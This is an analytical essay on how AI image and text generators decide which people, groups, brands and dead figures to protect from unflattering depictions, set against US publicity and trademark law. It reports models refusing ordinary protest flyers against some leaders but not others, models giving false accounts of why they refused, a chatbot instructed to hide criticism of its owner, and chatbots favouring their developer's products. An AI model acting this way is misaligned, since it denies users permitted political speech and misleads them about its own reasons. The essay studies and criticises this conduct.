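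Midjourney's block on pictures of the two candidates was weak. In June the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) still obtained misleading pictures of them in half of its tests. DIYPhotography's *Midjourney thinks Donald Trump is still the US president* reports that asking for "the president of the United States" could produce a picture of Trump. It adds that the refusal message attributed the block to a community vote.

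Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* no longer name any leader, and they describe the company's decision making as "not a democracy". They forbid images for political campaigns, images meant to influence an election, and "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures". As written, these rules treat Xi and Trump alike, but they also cover most political cartoons. It is unclear whether the filter still blocks Xi's name.

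Stability AI's protection of politicians changed even more abruptly. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent the same 400 prompts to three image services every week for 18 weeks. Stability AI blocked almost none of them until late October, when it began blocking about 64%. It blocked 96% of prompts about people on the presidential tickets, compared with 31.5% for other politicians. The blocking stopped two weeks after the vote, and the researchers found no clear change in the company's written policy.

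Voters have an interest in not being deceived just before they vote, so the timing is defensible. But a fake arrest photograph could have damaged a candidate in August too, and Stability AI would probably have allowed it.

### Flyers against Xi and Trump

The best recent test of how models treat different leaders used text. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, tested ten models from six developers. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that do not (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). The researchers worked in English from Australia and turned off the cloud services' additional filters.

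When they asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% about the free ones. The Board's automated classification of refusals agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the gap. The table shows how many of five requests for a flyer against a named leader three of the models refused:

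| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five attempts are too few to say much about any one leader, but the overall pattern is hard to explain by chance. The pattern also doesn't match local law very closely. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, yet Gemini and Llama wrote every flyer against Erdoğan. Claude refused four of the five flyers against Lai, even though Taiwan protects political speech.

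Some models seem to treat Taiwan itself as a sensitive subject. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other free places. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, probably refused 25% of the Taiwan requests and 2.6% of the others. The Board's table attributes those two figures to Gemini 3 Flash, but the Board writes in its text that Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing. The table matches the text if its rows are in alphabetical order by model, so it probably mislabels six models.

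Unequal treatment is avoidable. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers or limericks, and GPT-5.2 refused 23% of requests about free places and 24% of those about restrictive ones. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The models' explanations were often false, so a user has little reason to trust a model's account of why it protected a king. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the testers that it did not make such flyers about any political leader, but it made all five against Trump. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) found a similar gap in other models. Llama 3.3 claimed to refuse every request in 36 of 45 categories of harm, but on average it followed those rules only 21% of the time.

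Concern for protesters might explain some refusals. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer can get someone arrested. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments, often mentioning danger or legal risk. They were less likely to recommend supporting those governments too, so the refusals do not suggest admiration. Still, a protester in Bangkok is better placed than a model to judge the risk, and someone demonstrating in Brisbane may face very little risk.

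By contrast, an earlier study, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), found that the country involved had no effect on refusals. The Board's design is better suited to detecting favouritism because the Board changed only the target of an otherwise identical request, whereas the study drew its prompts from content that was already controversial or censored.

Image generators can also favour particular leaders. AFP's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds,' study says* (February 2026) reported that NewsGuard had asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT for pictures of five politicians with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Gemini refused to show Trump but showed the leaders of Israel, France, Ukraine and Britain. Grok made all five pictures and ChatGPT made none. Trump knew Epstein, so Google's filter may have treated that pairing as riskier, or Google may have been more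 careful about the American president. One small test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Safety benchmarks could make such refusals more common. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a test for image models, counts caricatures and parodies of political leaders as risky content. A developer that tuned its filter to this test would block ordinary newspaper cartoons.

### Groups and animals

Ethnic and religious groups can seldom sue over a demeaning picture, because defamation law usually requires a statement about particular members. Developers protect them anyway through rules on hate. Some also mention animals, which cannot complain at all:

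| Policy or filter | Ethnic and religious groups | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney's guidelines | Ban content that is racist or "derogatory to a community" | Named, but only under gore |
| OpenAI's September 2026 image tests | Hate is a category | No category |
| Google Cloud's image filter codes | Hate is a category | No category |
| Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude | Asks Claude to weigh fair treatment and the safety of vulnerable groups | Asks Claude to weigh the interests of non-human beings that matter morally |

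A dog has interests, unlike Mickey Mouse, but a generated picture of a beaten dog does not hurt any dog. Midjourney's gore rule mainly protects viewers. It could even work against animals, since a campaigner who wanted to show what happens in a slaughterhouse would break it. Of the four, only Anthropic's wording treats animals' interests as a reason in themselves. That wording matters more for requests that could affect real animals, such as a request for instructions for hurting one.

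A filter can also treat cruelty as a separate category. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVISION*, trained an image filter on ten categories, including animal cruelty, hate and political content. Their second test set, which is hand-labelled, has fifteen categories but none for animal cruelty.

Rules against hateful content do not protect all groups equally. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado put the same negative descriptions into sentences about different groups, and OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the sentences about women more often than those about men.

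Refusal rates can also miss unequal treatment. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) distinguishes four ways for a model to avoid writing a requested joke. It can refuse outright, suggest another approach without writing a joke, openly offer a different joke, or silently write one that ignores the request. If a model replaced cruel jokes with kind ones only for some groups, a count of refusals would not show it.

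Refusing demeaning pictures equally for every group may not be the right goal, because a picture of a minority that already faces violence may do more harm than the same picture of a group that does not. By the same reasoning, rulers should get less protection. Xi can imprison his critics, so he needs less protection from a cartoon than almost anyone.

### The developer's own interests

In February 2025, Grok users noticed an instruction for the chatbot to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk was then working for Trump's administration. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

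Even if that account is right, one employee was able to change what a widely used chatbot told people about its owner. Grok could answer the question and leave out the criticism, which is much harder for a user to notice than a refusal. In November 2025 Grok went further and described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed manipulative prompts.

Anthropic's constitution is more careful. Under it, Claude should weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause Anthropic, but otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical article about another company, it should help in the same way with one about Anthropic.

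The two parts of that rule can conflict, since an article could embarrass Anthropic precisely because Claude helped write it. The comparison with other companies settles most such cases, if the model follows it. A simple test would be to ask each model for the same satirical sketch of its own developer's chief executive and of a competitor's.

*DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025), which tests chatbots for manipulative behaviour, found a related tendency. Some models favoured their developer's products when asked questions that invited them to. This is a milder problem than hiding criticism of an owner, but users who ask a chatbot which chatbot to buy may not expect the answer to favour its developer's product.

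### Separating the motives

**Market access** explains the behaviour of Chinese models best. China requires generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", so a developer that ignored the rule could lose its home market. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined descriptions of 2,371 political figures by 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries, and found that refusals and omissions mostly suited each provider's domestic audience. Market access may also have influenced Holz, but it does not explain Claude's refusals to criticise Xi well, because Anthropic did not offer Claude in China.

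The evidence for public pressure is mainly timing. Midjourney blocked Biden and Trump soon after a critical report, and Stability AI acted two weeks before an election. Pressure also affects what developers measure. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Anthropic reports scoring 94% for political even-handedness on its own evaluation. That test compares answers to opposing sides of American politics, the subject of most domestic complaints, so it would not detect a model that mocks Trump but not Xi.

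Moral judgement is harder to isolate as a motive, because a developer will block racist caricatures whether it cares about minorities or only wants to keep its customers. The Grok instruction is much clearer evidence of bias towards the developer's side, although according to Babuschkin it was one employee's decision and not company policy.

Some protection may be unintentional. Osmonbekov describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers further trained an older Meta model, Llama 2, on 6,400 examples of Chinese state-scripted news. It then gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. If the refusals in the Board's test also come from training data, they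 will be harder to fix than Midjourney's ban, which Holz could have lifted by removing a phrase from a list.

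## Do the legal categories justify the pattern of protection?

Midjourney protected Xi Jinping, who had no legal claim, while people with good claims often get nothing from developers. The table compares nine kinds of depicted party under US law, assuming that a user requests an unflattering picture:

| Depicted party | Who bears the harm | Main legal claims | Typical developer rule | Who can trigger protection |
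|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living film star | The star | Publicity, for commercial uses; defamation, with proof of actual malice | Name filter, with an opt-out or opt-in | The star, an agent or a union |
| Private person | That person | Defamation; false light in some states | Users need consent, which filters cannot check | That person, after finding the picture |
| Dead star with an estate | Relatives, and perhaps the star | Post-mortem right in some states | Available until the estate objects | Whoever controls the estate |
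| Dead person without an estate | Friends and relatives, and perhaps the dead person | Usually none that anyone uses | No specific rule | Usually nobody |
| Global cola brand | Shareholders and staff | Tarnishment; confusion | Most models draw the logo | The company |
| Local bakery | Owner and staff | Defamation, if viewers take the picture as fact | No specific rule | The owner, after finding the picture |
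| Studio character | The studio | Copyright | Some filters block the name | The studio |
| Unknown illustrator's character | The illustrator | Copyright, at least in the drawings | No specific filter | The illustrator, one picture at a time |
| Religious founder | Believers | None | OpenAI lists religious satire as a risk | The developer |

Developers' rules match the legal claims only roughly. Most models in the Sony test readily drew logos, even though a federal statute protects a cola company against insults to its brand. OpenAI also treats satire of a prophet as something to guard against, though nobody can sue on a prophet's behalf. Claims and filters match better for studio characters, so developers may be responding more to the size of the possible damages than to the existence of a right.

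The table also shows that people who are harmed cannot always object. When the subject is dead or sacred, relatives, friends and believers are the most likely to mind, but they have no formal say unless one of them controls an estate.

### Three matched pairs

Marilyn Monroe and a lesser-known actress who died in California in the same decade had much the same interest in how people would remember them, but California can protect only the lesser-known actress, because Monroe legally counts as a New York resident. The rule looks even stranger in the case of Jimi Hendrix, which Post and Rothman cite in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity*. Hendrix was also a New York resident when he died in 1970, and New York gives nobody who died then a right of publicity. But Washington, where he grew up, protects dead people wherever they lived, and a federal appeals court enforced that law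 for the owners of his rights. A T-shirt seller could therefore owe them money in Seattle for a shirt that would raise no publicity claim in New York City.

The law of a dead person's home state is a poor basis for deciding whether their face deserves protection, though it is a sensible way to decide who inherits their house. A developer has even less reason to rely on it, since its product works in every state at once, and OpenAI ignored domicile when it let estates opt out of Sora. Legal history, rather than anything about the two women, explains the difference in protection between Monroe and the other actress.

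A better reason to distinguish the cola brand from the bakery is that a dilution claim lets an owner stop a use that confuses nobody. This takes words and images away from everyone else, so Congress had good grounds for keeping the number of claimants small. If every bakery had the same claim, people who joke about local businesses would face many more lawsuits. That gives a developer a reason to let people mock the bakery, but not to let them make a believable fake of mouldy loaves there.

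The usual reasons for treating celebrities and private people differently, such as a celebrity's access to the media, favour private people, but celebrities still tend to receive more money under publicity law.

Early publicity disputes often involved people much more like the neighbour. Around 1900, a flour company used a photograph of a teenager, Abigail Roberson, in its advertisements without her consent. She said that people who recognised her had jeered at her, and that this had made her ill. New York's highest court rejected her claim in 1902. After a public outcry, the legislature passed the law that two voice actors later used against Lovo.

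California's statute has a similar origin. According to Post and Rothman, legislators passed it in 1971 as a privacy measure, so that ordinary people whose faces had no commercial value could claim a minimum sum. Celebrities now often use it to protect the commercial value of their faces.

History and money therefore explain much of this difference. Ease of filtering explains some of the rest, since a celebrity's name is easier to block than a photograph of a neighbour. OpenAI avoids this problem for children by blocking edits to photographs of them.

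### Should developers follow the law anyway?

Developers have good reasons to use the law's categories despite these oddities. Legislators and judges answer to the public and publish their reasons, whereas David Holz would not publish Midjourney's list of banned terms. Courts have also spent decades working out exceptions for news, parody and history, which a company's policy team could not easily replace. Companies must obey the law in any case, and a refusal policy that ignored it could be very expensive.

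Publicity law offers little predictability, which should be another advantage of relying on legal categories. Missouri's highest court let the hockey player Tony Twist sue over a comic-book gangster who shared his name, while California's protected a comic that depicted the Winter brothers as half-worms. Courts ruled against a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges but in favour of a realistic print of the golfer Tiger Woods. Georgia's highest court ruled against busts of Martin Luther King Jr., whereas a federal judge in Alabama allowed the retailer Target to sell a plaque honouring Rosa Parks. Post and Rothman blame the law for forbidding certain uses of identity without specifying what harm they do. They counted about 18 published decisions in the 1970s and 112 in the 2010s, so more precedents have not solved the problem.

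The exceptions are also hard to build into a filter. In New York, the model Christie Brinkley won a case over a poster of her, but a man photographed on the street by an art photographer lost his, even though the photographer was asking $20,000 to $30,000 for the picture. The courts treated the poster as merchandise and the street photograph as art. The difference lay partly in how the sellers presented the pictures, and that information isn't available to a filter in advance.

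A filter blocks a picture without a hearing and before anybody has seen it, whereas a court awards damages only after hearing the speaker, and usually after the public has been able to see the work. American judges are very reluctant to ban speech in advance, so a developer that refuses every request that might lead to a claim for damages gives claimants more than most courts would. A refusal burdens the user less than a court order would, because another product may make the picture and the user is still free to draw it by hand. But if the few largest developers adopt the same rule, most users will encounter it.

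Developers must still obey the law, but these points are a reason not to apply a legal claim to uses it doesn't cover. For example, a developer would be doing this if it blocked every picture of a celebrity's face because some advertisements with that face would be unlawful.

### Which interest a refusal protects

In 2006 the law professors Stacey Dogan and Mark Lemley proposed a narrower basis for the right of publicity. They wanted courts to model it on trademark law, which mainly addresses confusion and, for famous marks, dilution. *What Trademark Law Is Learning from the Right of Publicity* (Beebe, 2019) recounts their view that courts had adopted trademark law's powers without its limits and so created "a mutant version of trademark policy".

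Their proposal would permit most pictures of the film star, since hardly anyone would think she endorsed a picture of herself driving drunk. It would protect the neighbour even less, since the neighbour's picture advertises nothing and the neighbour's name is not famous. This is a reasonable result for a commercial right, but a developer that wants to protect people from humiliation needs another principle.

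Post and Rothman offer a more useful starting point by dividing publicity claims into four interests:

- *Performance.* Hugo Zacchini's act consisted of being shot from a cannon, and a television station broadcast all 15 seconds of it. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing, because viewers who had seen the act for free might not pay for it at a fair.
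- *Commercial value.* A company can exploit this by implying an endorsement, by cheapening a famous person's image or by using a name in advertising without paying. The person does not always have to be famous. Facebook used its members' names and pictures to advertise products to their friends, and a court let the members sue.
- *Control.* This is a general interest in deciding how other people use one's identity, even when a use causes no other harm.
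- *Dignity.* This covers uses that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The wrestler Hulk Hogan relied on it when a news site published a video of him having sex.

A developer can respond differently to each interest. Commercial value is mostly at risk when somebody uses a picture in advertising, so terms of use can often protect it and a filter may be unnecessary. The performance interest matters when a model reuses an actor's recorded work. Post and Rothman suggested in 2020 that Tom Cruise could object if a studio rebuilt his *Top Gun* performance from the original footage, but not on this ground if it hired an actor to imitate him. A video model that has learned from thousands of clips doesn't clearly fit either case.

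An opt-out list like OpenAI's serves the interest in control, since a person on the list can block flattering pictures as well as critical ones. Post and Rothman argue that the government could not constitutionally enforce such a broad right in public debate, because it would let people veto what others say about them. OpenAI can still offer the list, but the argument counts against the policy, especially when the person on the list is a politician.

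The neighbour's main interest is dignity, which does not depend on fame or market value. That interest gives a developer a reason to refuse requests for particular scenes rather than requests that name particular people.

A dignity rule could easily become too broad, though. *Privacy, Property, and Publicity* (Lemley, 2018), a review of a book by Rothman, warns that the privacy right from which publicity law grew was "capacious, unruly, poorly cabined, and intolerant of free speech". Lemley thinks a right against deception might produce more reasonable limits. The warning is fair, because good satire often offends its target. A developer that refuses pictures to protect dignity should therefore set a high threshold for refusal, particularly for pictures of people in power.

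### Can anyone harm the dead?

When OpenAI restricts videos of Robin Williams, it may be protecting his daughter, Williams himself, or both. It can protect Williams only if the dead have interests, which philosophers have long disputed.

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), the philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed whether the dead can have interests and rights. *The interests of the dead* (2006) contrasts his view with the philosopher Ernest Partridge's. Feinberg thought that some interests outlive a person, as the debts of an estate do. Partridge replied that an interest needs somebody to have it, and that nobody is left to have it after death.

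The main argument on Feinberg's side starts from cases where living people seem to be harmed without knowing it. Suppose a man's friends ridicule him behind his back, and he never finds out or suffers any consequences. Many people think this is still bad for him. If harm does not require him to notice, then his inability to notice after death does not rule out posthumous harm. Critics answer that the ridiculed man still exists. According to Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, this is the most important objection for defenders of posthumous harm to answer.

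The standard answer, which Feinberg later adopted, is that the person is harmed while alive. Suppose Robin Williams wanted nobody to make digital copies of him. A video made in 2025 then makes it true that, while he was alive, his wish was going to be frustrated. Heathwood compares this to a woman who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette. If she smokes another in five years, today's cigarette was not her last, but nothing has travelled back in time to change it. Zelda Williams's objection that the videos were not what her father would want fits this account well.

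Wishes that people no longer have are a problem for the account. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to at fifty, it seems odd to say that missing the ride harms him. The dead no longer want anything either. A defender can reply that the boy changed his mind, whereas Robin Williams died without changing his, but Heathwood points out that the ride seems just as unimportant if the boy lost his wish through a blow to the head.

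Another philosopher, Barbara Baum Levenbook, argues that degradation is bad for people in itself, even after death, and regardless of their wishes. On this view, a video of King making monkey noises would be bad for him whether or not he had ever considered the possibility. But defenders of this view still have to explain when the harm occurs, and why something should be bad for a person who would not have cared about it. Heathwood leaves the question open.

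A developer can draw some conclusions without deciding whether the dead can be harmed. If ignoring dead people's wishes harms them, a forgotten actor who hated the idea of digital copies has as strong an interest as Robin Williams, and an executor who licenses the actor's face may be acting against that interest. If nothing harms the dead, only living people count, and protection should fade as those who knew the person die. Neither view justifies protecting only people whose faces were valuable or who lived in a state whose law protects the dead.

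The two views differ on how long protection should last. Immanuel Kant wrote that someone who spreads an evil falsehood about him a century from now harms him now, which gives no obvious reason to end protection after 40 or 70 years. In a review of Don Herzog's book on defaming the dead, Williams (2018) criticises Herzog for not adequately explaining why and how an interest in reputation fades. Grief is a simpler reason for a time limit, and even if Partridge is right, the recently dead should be protected for the sake of their children and friends.

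### Does a company's reputation matter in itself?

Beebe notes that companies have no right of publicity, apparently because they cannot feel humiliated, yet trademark owners can use tarnishment law as if their brands had dignity. In one case, the New York Stock Exchange objected to being associated with gambling. Beebe argues that trademark law has therefore become more like publicity law, the reverse of what Dogan and Lemley hoped for, and that both increasingly favour the already famous. Beebe also admits that scholars tend to exaggerate such trends by citing extreme cases. The dog toy maker's victory over Jack Daniel's in August 2026 suggests that this trend has limits.

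Damage to a company's reputation can still hurt people. The bakery's owner could lose her income and her standing in the town, her staff could lose their jobs, and customers who believe the fake photograph may stop going to a bakery they liked.

When a false article appears under a newspaper's name, most of the harm is to people, because readers become less able to tell which reports to believe. The article could also damage an institution that took a century to build and may seem to matter beyond its current members, but there is little need to add a separate interest that belongs to the company. Harm to people is also a better guide to who needs protection than fame is, because a small firm's owner may have nearly everything at stake in one reputation.

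### Three alternative rules

A developer could replace the legal categories with a more general test. These are three candidates:

- *Severity.* Refuse a picture that is likely to do serious harm to an identifiable living person, famous or not.
- *Consent.* Refuse a realistic picture of any real person who has not agreed to it. An estate can agree for the dead.
- *Deception.* Refuse a picture that viewers would probably mistake for evidence of something that never happened.

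The severity rule is close to a proposal by the legal scholar Kadri, who wants courts to consider the narrow interests that everyone has in preventing certain uses of their image. The deception rule follows Lemley's preference. The table applies all three to a sample request for each party:

| Request | Severity | Consent | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film star drunk at the wheel, realistic | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
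| Neighbour in the same scene | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dead star shoplifting, realistic | Refuse if it would badly hurt a relative | Refuse unless the estate agrees | Refuse |
| Dead person without an estate in the same scene | Refuse if it would badly hurt a relative or friend | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cola bottle with teeth floating in it | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Realistic mouldy loaves at a named bakery | Refuse if it could ruin the owner | Allow | Refuse |
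| Studio character in a garden | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Unknown illustrator's character in a garden | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Cartoon of a religious founder | Allow | Allow | Allow |

All three rules treat the star and the neighbour alike, and none depends on where a dead person lived. But none protects copyright owners, so a developer would still need a separate rule for characters. The developer could let anyone submit a reference drawing for a filter to match, which would help the illustrator, but people would also submit characters they do not own.

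The tests in the table also all fail to protect groups. A racist cartoon shows no identifiable person and deceives nobody, so it would pass every test. A developer would need a separate rule on hatred, and would have to word it carefully to keep allowing cartoons of prophets.

The consent rule fails most clearly on politics and history, because it would let senators veto realistic satire of themselves and would keep anyone who died without an estate out of historical scenes. It also relies on users to tell the truth about consent.

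The deception rule would not have protected many of the women whose photographs Grok altered. Everyone on X could see that Grok had made the pictures, but the pictures were still humiliating. Applying the rule also requires facts that a filter cannot check, such as whether the film star really drove drunk or the bakery really sold mouldy bread.

The severity rule handles the Grok pictures correctly, and it can also stop a cruel cartoon of a schoolgirl, which the other two rules would allow. But it requires a guess about what will happen to the picture. The star herself might want the drunk-driving scene to plan a film, and the filter would probably refuse her too. The rule also fits economic harm badly. Paul Lehrman may have lost work because Lovo sold a clone of his voice, but the sale did not humiliate him. If the rule counts lost income, studios and brand owners will ask for the same treatment,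 and a developer would need to explain why a voice actor's wages matter more than a studio's licence fees. The best answer is that he may depend on his wages to live, but a filter cannot tell whether he does.

The severity rule is still the best of the three for pictures of people, because its mistakes are easier to correct. Someone who wants to criticise a senator for taking a bribe might be refused a realistic picture of the handover, even if the bribe was real, but could still publish a cartoon or the court record. A woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her has no comparable remedy.
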